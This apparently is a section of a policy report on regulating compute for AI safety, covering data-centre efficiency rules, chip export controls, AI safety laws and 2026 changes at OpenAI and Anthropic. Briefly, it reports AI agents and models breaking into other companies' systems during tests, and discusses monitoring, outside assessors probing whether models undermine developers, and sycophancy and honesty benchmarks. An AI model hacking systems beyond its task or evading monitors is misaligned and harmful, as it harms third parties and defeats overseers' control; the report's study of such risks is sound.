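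The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), estimates that all its changes together would save businesses about €760 million a year, plus a one-time €2.9 billion. The bill covers much more than data centres, so these sums do not measure the cost of the data-centre rules.

A public register published in August 2026 gives a first look at how operators have responded. Of the roughly 1,000 data centres that had to report, 319 did so under their own names and 166 anonymously. Germany's environment agency says just over a third of German data centres already met future efficiency limits. About a third of those that reported individually had a power usage effectiveness (PUE) above 1.5. Heat reuse was nearly 3%.

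These figures can't show how much the law has achieved. Operators already had a reason to save electricity, because they pay for it, and the register has no earlier edition for comparison. Operators with good figures may also have been more willing to publish them. The limits look binding for the least efficient third and irrelevant for the most efficient third. The existing rules for new buildings would require much more heat reuse.

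A stricter efficiency limit can also increase the amount of computing. A data centre limited to a 15-megawatt grid connection can run 10 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.5 and about 11.5 megawatts, or 15% more, at a PUE of 1.3. AI developers may rent the extra capacity, but safety research gains only if they use some of it for that work.

Efficiency limits affect how much electricity the industry uses. Researchers from the Umweltinstitut München, the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research and AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, projected that the relaxed rules would raise consumption by about 9 terawatt-hours in 2045. In another forecast, German data centres use about 80 terawatt-hours in total that year. Two of the three organisations campaign against the bill, and the projection depends on how fast the industry grows.

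Operators disagree about the rules. Bothe (2026) says in *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes*, a submission for AlgorithmWatch, that large American technology companies had asked for many of the planned changes to Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, while most German and European operators saw few problems with the existing law or liked the competitive advantage it gave them. The Bundestag's *Unterschiedliche Bewertungen der Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) summarises an October committee hearing at which a representative of the German data-centre association welcomed ambitious efficiency requirements, provided that regulators could verify them and operators could influence the result. An AI developer that already spent heavily on safety might similarly support a minimum safety-spending requirement that its competitors would struggle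 to meet.

### A renewable-power duty that operators had already met

German data centres have had to cover 50% of their electricity with renewable power since January 2024, and must cover 100% from January 2027, according to an English text of the Act from EUDCA, the European data-centre association. The bill would delay the 100% requirement to 2030.

The Act counts a data centre's electricity as renewable if the operator buys guarantees of origin, the European counterpart of renewable energy certificates. An operator can buy them from a Norwegian hydroelectric plant while its own electricity comes from a gas plant. Bothe points out that a data centre with no grid connection and its own gas turbines could claim to be fully renewable this way.

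He also cites a study for the European Commission that found that German data centres covered 98% of their electricity with certified renewable power in 2024. The law required only 50%, so it did not constrain the industry as a whole, though it may have constrained a few operators. Even the 100% duty would cost little to meet. Germany's data centres used about 21.3 terawatt-hours in 2025, and covering the remaining 2% would take about 430,000 certificates. At an assumed price of €1 each, the whole industry could comply for less than half a million euros a year. The definition of renewable power therefore matters much more than whether the duty starts in 2027 or 2030.

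Bothe wants operators to use renewable power that is fed into the German grid and would not otherwise have been produced. Data centres of 20 megawatts or more would also have to match their consumption with renewable generation at every moment. A draft EU label for data centres would similarly recognise certificates only from plants no more than ten years old in the data centre's electricity price zone, and only for power generated in the same 15 minutes as the data centre used it.

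The age limit is a practical substitute for proof that a plant is additional, since an inspector can check when it opened but can't see whether investors would have built it anyway. It would exclude old Norwegian dams but still admit a five-year-old wind farm that needed no help to get built. A safety floor could similarly count only research projects that began after the law took effect, although a developer could close an old project and reopen it under another name.

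### The EU's reporting scheme

EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use. Germany's threshold is 300 kilowatts, with a first reporting deadline of 1 July 2025, according to a Bundestag document. A bill would raise the German threshold to 500 kilowatts, which would remove data centres between 300 and 500 kilowatts from the register soon after they entered it.

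The bill would also let operators withhold trade secrets. Bothe objects that the German draft he examined protected information that is secret under European *or* national law, while the EU directive requires it to be secret under both. German law defines trade secrets more broadly, so the change would let operators withhold more. The data-centre association wanted figures for individual sites kept confidential, and Google called unlimited publication a security risk.

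A safety floor would need records of past spending, and AI developers would probably raise the same objections to publishing them. The German register suggests that a reporting duty isn't enough without enforcement. Fewer than half the data centres had entered their figures, and spot checks of the other operators' websites didn't find the information.

The EU was still negotiating its energy label for data centres in autumn 2026. The label would grade energy efficiency from A to G and show water use, but operators could choose whether to display it. Minimum efficiency standards are due to follow in 2027, and neither they nor the label would affect what the computers are used for.

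### Permits and grid connections elsewhere

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in 2022 and invited companies to compete for a limited amount of capacity. Applicants had to meet a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower, and in 2023 the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four of them. It opened a second round in December 2025.

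Many companies built across the border instead. Data-centre capacity in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over 1,000 in 2024, according to the market researcher DC Byte, which also counts projects under construction or planned. Singapore's pause can't explain all of that growth, because Johor has cheaper land and demand for AI rose sharply over the same years. But some of the construction that Singapore lost clearly moved to Johor.

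Singapore's competition for data centre permits is a more promising model for AI safety than its pause on new data centres. The government weighed applicants' contribution to the economy as well as their efficiency, so it had some influence over who would use the electricity and for what. A government could use a similar competition to favour applicants that reserved computing for safety research. It would have to write that commitment into the permit, because a data centre can improve its power usage effectiveness (PUE) without reserving any computing for safety.

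In Ireland, data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023. The grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin, and some developers planned to generate their own power from gas. In December 2025 the energy regulator adopted a policy requiring new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches their demand. After a six-year transition, they must also cover 80% of their annual electricity use with additional renewable power from Ireland.

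A data centre that uses 1 terawatt-hour a year would therefore need 800 gigawatt-hours from new Irish projects, whereas under current German law it could buy certificates from plants that have been running for decades. The Irish rule should redirect much more investment toward wind and solar farms than the German law does, if the regulator enforces it. No one has measured its effect yet because it is too new, and some companies may build in another country instead.

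Texas's rules mainly address the reliability of the grid. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, and be ready to cut their consumption in an emergency. These conditions should discourage companies from reserving power for projects they may never build. A pause on grid approvals followed in August 2026, but it is too recent to show whether developers will wait, generate their own power or move to another state.

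Barbose lists Minnesota's exemption for data centres' electricity use among the minor changes that states have made to their renewable and clean-electricity standards since January 2025. Such an exemption can become important if data centres grow quickly. Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours under a 50% standard, and a data centre then adds another 2 million. Without an exemption, the utility's requirement rises from 5 million megawatt-hours to 6 million. With one, it stays at 5 million, which is less than 42% of its total sales. The data centre's owner might still buy renewable power voluntarily, as many technology companies do.

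These rules have affected the efficiency, power supply and location of data centres to varying degrees. None of the evidence from them concerns how computing is divided between safety and capability research. An AI developer can run either kind of research on the same chips, and measuring electricity use would not distinguish between them.

### What the chip controls changed

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting its most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia, the leading designer, made slower versions for Chinese customers, and in 2023 the government extended the controls to those. It has since loosened some of the controls, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues were still urging Congress and the Commerce Department to close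 gaps in the controls.

The controls limit compute for one country's developers and have changed several times. Observers have looked for effects on smuggling, AI training methods and Chinese investment in chips.

China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with about 204 billion, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion. Only the third came after the controls. China had started funding a domestic chip industry eight years before them, and the second fund was already almost 50% larger than the first. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chip makers a protected market, but any estimate of how much of the third fund they caused would be a guess.

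Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese competitors. He has a direct interest, since Nvidia loses sales under the controls. Supporters reply that Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers, partly because of the controls on equipment. Both could be right, because the controls could increase Chinese investment in substitutes and still leave China with less computing power for years.

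The argument about training methods centres on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. The H800 was one of the versions Nvidia made for China, and its main weakness was slower communication between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to hide those delays, which is good evidence that the controls influenced at least part of their research.

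DeepSeek's other methods, such as running only a small part of a large model for each word, would save any developer money. Training was also becoming cheaper everywhere. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with this trend.

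At that pace, a developer that lost 20% of its compute could regain its old level of performance in less than three months. It would remain behind unrestricted competitors, who would gain from the same improvements. But the dangers of an AI model depend on what it can do, so more efficient training weakens any fixed limit on inputs.

Some chips also reach China illegally. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent computing in other countries, which the controls restrict much less. The controls therefore limit Chinese companies' compute less than export figures suggest. Any estimate of how developers responded to the controls depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much compute they lost.

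Researchers could examine whether Chinese developers changed the share of their published work that concerned safety after the October 2022 chip controls. A change would be suggestive, but it would not be enough to identify the effect of the controls, because ChatGPT appeared the following month and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on, and Chinese regulation of AI expanded over the same period. Developers also rarely publish how they divide their compute.

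### Whether slower progress gives safety research more time

People who favour limits on compute can accept that safety research might lose some compute and still argue that slower progress makes everyone safer. More capable systems would arrive later, so researchers would have more time to prepare.

In the starting example, the company uses 50 units of computing a year for capability research and 5 for safety. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once capability research has used 500 units in total. Without a limit, that takes 10 years, during which safety gets 50 units. A limit that cuts both by a fifth leaves 40 units a year for capability research and 4 for safety. The danger then arrives after 12.5 years, but safety has still received 50 units by that point, the same as without the limit.

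The benefit has to come from the extra time itself. Researchers would have two and a half more years to think, universities could train more of them, and governments could write better laws. Researchers may also learn more from the same amount of computing if it is spread over more years, because they can learn from one experiment before designing the next. Gan's model includes such effects, which help explain why delay reduces the risk in its main case.

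The result changes if the developer doesn't cut evenly. If it keeps safety at 5 units a year, the slower progress is a large gain, because safety gets at least 62.5 units before the danger arrives. If it protects capability research instead, the danger still arrives after 10 years but safety gets only 30 units, so the limit has made matters worse. A rule on allocation is therefore valuable even to someone whose main aim is delay.

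The delay also depends on who faces the limit. If one country restricts its developers and others don't, the restricted developers may fall behind without delaying the first dangerous systems by much. The export controls instead restrict developers in rival countries. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain more time to manage risks. A one-year lead would let American developers slow down for up to a year without losing first place. They would still have to choose to slow down, and competition among American companies gives each a reason not to.

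### Bans on new data centres

Fist and colleagues want tighter limits on China's compute but oppose broad bans on data centres in America. They fear that disruption caused by AI could lead to a political backlash and badly reasoned laws, such as those bans. They want the government to ensure that companies can build data centres in America and get enough electricity for them.

Their preferred policies would focus on AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. A broad ban does poorly on the first two criteria because it would stop a hospital's data centre as well as one for automated AI research. It could also fail the third, because a company that had already built large data centres would keep them, while a more cautious competitor that had waited could not catch up.

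This is a strong objection to a ban meant to increase safety research. But many supporters want a ban to slow AI as a whole or to protect electricity and water supplies, and the objection is weaker against a ban with those aims. A temporary ban might also give lawmakers time to write a narrower rule. Singapore, for instance, replaced its pause with conditional permits.

Germany's Left party wants to halt permits for data centres until the government has studied how many the country needs, while the Greens would give efficient ones priority for grid connections. Denmark plans to put households, health care and car charging ahead of large data centres when allocating electricity.

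The Left's motion comes closest to regulating what computing is used for. After the halt, authorities would weigh each project's social benefit and the need for it against its electricity and water use. They could count safety research as a benefit. But they would decide before construction, and the operator could later switch the same chips to capability research within a day. To have a lasting effect on safety work, the permit would need a condition that applied for as long as the data centre ran, and the authorities would need regular access to records of how the operator used its chips.

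## What AI developers have done under safety laws and without them

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law that applies to AI developers above a compute threshold. None of these laws sets an amount of money or compute that developers must spend on safety. But some of their requirements have applied since August 2025, so they provide early evidence about AI developers themselves, which the studies of wind farms and health insurers can't. Developers also made several large changes that no law required.

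### What the laws require

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's heaviest duties depend mainly on how much computation it used to train a model. At 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model could do serious harm across the EU. California and New York set thresholds ten times higher and reserve their main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
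|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Duties begin | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |
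| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315, the newest of the four, also starts from a compute threshold.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. California requires large developers to write one and follow it, but lets them decide how demanding it is. Two companies could both comply even if one's framework takes hundreds of researchers to carry out and the other's takes ten.

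The EU comes closest to regulating resources. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Under the code, a company's management should make sure that the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate staff, money and compute. The code sets no amounts, so a company that devotes 2% of its compute to safety could claim to comply as easily as one that devotes 20%.

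The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, or $1 million about every 16 minutes. The EU's maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's turnover was $4.6 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine is about $138 million, and that will be several times higher once the 2026 figures apply. If only money mattered, the EU law should affect developers much more than California's. A company might still obey California's law to avoid a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

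### Which came first

Developers started most of the practices in these laws before the laws applied.

| Date | Change | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI pledges 20% of its secured compute to safety research | No law requires it |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework | EU duties are almost two years away |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish frameworks | EU duties are over a year away |
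| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate framework for California | California's duties begin within days |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | California's law is in force |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | The EU gains the power to fine that month |
| November 2026 | OpenAI signs up outside assessors and Anthropic delays a training run | No law requires either |

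Outside testing also began before the laws. The nonprofit now called METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and the British government's AI Security Institute was testing unreleased models the following year. California's law only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, while the EU code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

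The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on its rules for the largest models in December 2023. A company that published a safety framework in 2024 may therefore have been responding partly to a law that didn't yet apply. This is less plausible for Anthropic, which published its framework before the negotiators reached that agreement.

Independent safety ratings of AI developers improved a little. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades developers on safety, gave Anthropic a C in December 2024 and a C+ a year later. OpenAI rose from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. The EU's first legal duties took effect between the two sets of grades, but the group had also changed its criteria. Each grade depends partly on what a company discloses, and these laws mostly require disclosure, so a company could improve its grade by publishing more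 about work it was already doing. In the later set, no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI systems smarter than people.

There is even less evidence on hiring. Developers don't publish regular counts of their safety staff, so nobody can compare the numbers before and after a law took effect.

The clearest response to a law is the framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic already had a voluntary policy and kept it separate from the new framework, which may have been sensible because California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. But the separation also illustrates a weakness in the approach, because a law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less.

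### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The pledge is the closest any large developer has come to adopting a compute floor, though no one was responsible for enforcing it.

OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute secured by July 2023 and was spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company's total use then grew to 300 units a year, those 5 units would be less than 2% of it. A legal minimum set as a share of each year's compute would avoid this problem.

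In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled even that pledge and had turned down the team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

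Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that month that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team, less than a year after announcing it. In August, Fortune (2024) covered wider departures among safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left the company, estimated that about 16 people remained from a group that once had around 30.

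A lack of concern among OpenAI's leaders doesn't seem to explain the failure. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now the company's chief scientist, recalls that research results in mid-2023 convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime, and that they spent that night wondering how to alert others. The company made its pledge at about the same time. Some of its senior people were clearly worried, but the safety team still lost the competition for chips.

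This is a fairly good argument for a legal requirement over a promise, but the requirement would need to set an amount for each year. Even a regulator with full access to OpenAI's records could not have proved a breach in May 2024, because the company could have said it had until July 2027.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The company removed that commitment when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

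The usual defence of such a change is that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones go ahead. This is a real problem for voluntary commitments, and a law covering every leading developer would reduce it. OpenAI's pledge of compute to its safety team failed for a different reason. Keeping the pledge would have slowed the company down a bit, but it didn't depend on what other developers did.

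California's law took effect less than two months before Anthropic dropped the pledge. The law might have contributed by making a public promise to pause riskier, but competition seems the more likely reason, because the fine is small and Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in a separate document.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. A study that measured safety by developers' published commitments would have recorded a large increase at OpenAI in 2023 and a decrease at Anthropic in 2026, but neither change matched what the company later did.

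### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger monitoring, security and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. It also paused some of its training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the monitoring takes substantial computing power. With a 20% overhead, a job that needs 100 units of compute would need another 20 to watch what the model is doing.

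OpenAI has also reportedly moved 5–10% of its compute toward safety. That would be a large shift, comparable to the low starting floor of about 5% that the AI Futures Project proposes. But it could consist entirely of monitoring, with no added research. If half of OpenAI's compute went to jobs with a 20% monitoring overhead, monitoring would take up 10% of the total, and if a quarter did, 5%. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts that would show whether it added any research.

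Monitoring is valuable because it might catch the next break-in. But spending on it is more like a factory's inspection costs than its research budget, so legislators who wanted new methods for controlling AI would not get them by funding monitoring.

By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, monitoring every internal use in which a model can operate tools, and conducting a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

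On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, examining whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether anyone would notice if a model tried. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

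In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for embedding evaluators when nobody forced it to. He also points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, and that the new agreements fall short of that. OpenAI instead presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. The new assessments are a real improvement on earlier practice, but they are another case of a company doing less than it voluntarily promised.

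### Anthropic's staff moves and delay

In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin's article. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. The delay is at least six weeks, which Dario Amodei considers substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

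Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run models. Some of these employees may be among the roughly 150 engineers whom Anthropic reportedly reassigned in August, so adding the figures could count them twice.

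The Week's *Anthropic* puts the company's workforce at about 5,300. A hundred people are about 2% of that, and 250 would be just under 5%. Either number must be a larger share of the technical staff, since many of the 5,300 work in sales, law and other departments.

Reassigning a company's own engineers to safety work is a better sign than hiring safety researchers from universities would be, because it takes staff away from capability research without shrinking anyone else's safety team. The risk is that the company can move them back just as quickly.

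It is harder to tell how much of their work is safety research. The new projects cover alignment, monitoring, safeguards and security. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws, is replacing outside software with its own and has built restricted computing clusters so that hackers can't steal its models. This work protects the public if it keeps criminals from getting a dangerous model. It also protects trade secrets, so Anthropic would presumably have done some of it for commercial reasons. Deciding how much of it a law should count as safety work is a separate problem.

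When a training run is delayed, Anthropic can use the chips for other research or to serve customers. It has not published which it chose.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows in unusual detail what a leading developer spends on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The proportions of that spending given below come from a partly estimated breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

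| Use of compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to its chatbot, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and the company's own use, at least | 52% | 66% |

The last row includes safety research, capability research and the staff's everyday use of Anthropic's models. The accounts would look the same whether safety received 2% of the company's compute or 20%. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it.

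The AI Futures Project wants developers to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers. Anthropic used at most 34%, even counting free users, so it would have to more than double that share. The project's proposed 25% minimum for safety would have required Anthropic to spend about $2.2 billion in six months, well over a third of what it spent on training, research and internal use. A 5% minimum would have required about $450 million, and Anthropic may already have been spending that much on safety.

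Anthropic's 66% is just above the threshold of about 64% at which, in Gan's model, safety compute is better taken from capability research. But the 66% includes safety research and internal use. If those made up even 3% of all compute, capability research's share would be below the threshold.

Anthropic has a strong reason to take compute for safety work from research rather than from paying customers. It says customers want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers brought in an average of almost $7 in revenue. The next dollar might bring in less, but taking $100 million of compute away from customers could still cost the company several hundred million dollars. Taking the same amount from research would cost it nothing that quarter, though it may fall behind competitors later.

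Rapid growth in spending also makes absolute figures misleading. Anthropic's compute bill almost quadrupled in a year. If the amount spent on compute for its safety teams had tripled, the company could truthfully have announced a large increase even though the teams' share of the bill had fallen by more than a fifth. Announcements that give a number of engineers or dollars without a total are therefore poor evidence that a developer's priorities have changed.

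Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay a month later is evidence against the second conclusion. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors and to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these documents are a much better guide to past spending than to future behaviour.

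### Why developers changed course

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own safety framework. The timing fits, and a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing cause. The law may also have contributed, because the second reason involves the safety framework. OpenAI wrote that framework voluntarily in 2023, but since January 2026 California has been able to fine large developers for breaking the frameworks they publish.

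Anthropic's delay in training its latest model is harder to explain. Amodei denies that any incident prompted it. Yet Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The hacks may have influenced the company's general attitude without causing this decision. Amodei's first stated concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

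Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. If incidents prompt developers to make changes, both should have made similar changes, with larger ones after worse incidents. Someone with access to all four companies' records could check this.

Staff probably matter as well, because experienced AI researchers can easily find another job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is a plausible way for safety practices to spread without a law, though Amodei is not a neutral source. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates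 may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

There is little sign that customers demanded the changes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and its revenue was 14 times higher than a year earlier. Customers either didn't know about the pledge or didn't care enough to leave. They may care more about security, since a business that gives an AI system access to its files wouldn't want it to break into things.

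Investors seem more likely to have discouraged Anthropic's delay than encouraged it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same two weeks in June. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company announced the delay 11 days later. Shareholders may not have objected to a short delay, or the company may have preferred to raise the money before announcing it. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, so the delay may also have been meant to appeal to them.

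The expectation of new laws could partly explain what AI developers did in November. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, which revived the prospect of federal AI rules, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Denar.mk's *Главниот истражувач на OpenAI предлага построги контроли врз вештачката интелигенција*. In the same report, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits until researchers can better understand and monitor AI models, an idea Altman supported. Amodei's November essay outlines a possible federal law and presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following it.

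A developer that expects a law has good reason to act early, because it can show legislators that the rule is practical and may end up with a law that costs its competitors more. Some German data-centre operators similarly liked efficiency rules they could already meet. But the elections can't explain what OpenAI did in August. The July break-in seems to have mattered most for OpenAI, while Anthropic's delay probably had several causes that its public statements don't separate.

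### Why nobody can estimate the laws' effect yet

No good comparison group exists for these laws. Every leading American developer sells in California and most sell in Europe, so the laws apply to all of them at once. Chinese developers face different rules and have fewer advanced chips, and companies too small to meet the laws' thresholds do a different kind of work.

Comparing each company with its own past can overstate or understate a law's effect. The EU gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, and OpenAI announced its pause 16 days later. In a before-and-after comparison, the pause would look like an effect of that power, although OpenAI said the reason was a break-in in July. Conversely, if a developer doubles its safety team in the year before a law takes effect because it expects the law, a comparison that starts on the law's first day will show no effect.

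The small number of companies would make a law's effect hard to measure even without these complications. Suppose three developers raised safety's share of their compute by 1, 2 and 12 percentage points after a law took effect. The average rise would be 5 points, but without the third company it would be 1.5. Studies of renewable mandates disagreed even though they could compare dozens of states.

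Most of the figures also come from the companies, which choose what to announce and when. They publicise engineers' moves to safety projects but seldom mention moves back. OpenAI announced its 20% compute pledge on its website, but the public learned from former employees and unnamed sources that it never provided the compute.

The duties in New York's law begin in January 2027, the earliest month in which Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run. If the run starts then, Anthropic's spending on capability research may jump just as the law takes effect, but the law will not have caused the increase.

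## Whether AI safety spending can be defined, checked and staffed

Safety work has no unit comparable to the megawatt-hour, which regulators can meter to enforce a renewable quota. A regulator could count dollars, chip-hours or researchers, but would first have to decide which of them went to safety, and developers do a lot of work that could be classified either way. Developers would also need people to do the extra research. The evidence on these problems is mostly company figures, proposals and models, with a few analogies from other kinds of research.

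### Three borderline cases

Developers train models to follow instructions partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. This training can make a model safer, for example by teaching it to refuse to help build a weapon, but it also makes the model a much better product by teaching it to do what users ask. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. A company would do most of this training even if it had no interest in safety.

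Developers also test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. Without such tests, nobody can sensibly decide whether to release a model, which is a good reason to count the tests as safety spending. But a test makes the public safer only if the company acts on the result, and EU law already requires some of this testing.

The third case is securing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but developers also have commercial reasons to protect them.

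Suppose the imaginary developer with a $10 billion research budget spends $250 million on understanding and controlling its models, $150 million on testing for dangerous abilities, $350 million on securing weights and $900 million on training models to follow instructions.

| What the law counts as safety | Reported spending | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research on understanding and controlling models | $250 million | 2.5% |
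| The above, plus tests for dangerous abilities | $400 million | 4% |
| The above, plus securing weights | $750 million | 7.5% |
| The above, plus training to follow instructions | $1,650 million | 16.5% |

A 5% floor would double the company's safety spending under the narrowest definition, but even a 15% floor would require no additional spending under the broadest. If lawmakers debated the percentage and left the definition to a regulator, the regulator would make the more important decision.

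### How much safety work also makes models more capable

If safety research makes models more powerful, some of the money required by a spending floor will speed up the development it was supposed to make safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) was an early attempt to measure part of this overlap between safety and capability. It combined models' results on capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely results on safety tests correlated with it.

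Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with models' general capability. These included tests of truthfulness, alignment and resistance to a fixed set of attacks. The correlation was much weaker for tests of bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and of the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

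These results show that a company could improve its score on many safety tests just by training a bigger model, so a law requiring higher scores on those tests might lead to no additional safety research. The results concern only tests, and they don't show that truthfulness research makes models more capable.

Better tests can fix some of this. In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues published a test called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts the answer it gives to a neutral question. Larger models knew more correct answers but were no more honest, so a company couldn't raise its honesty score just by adding compute.

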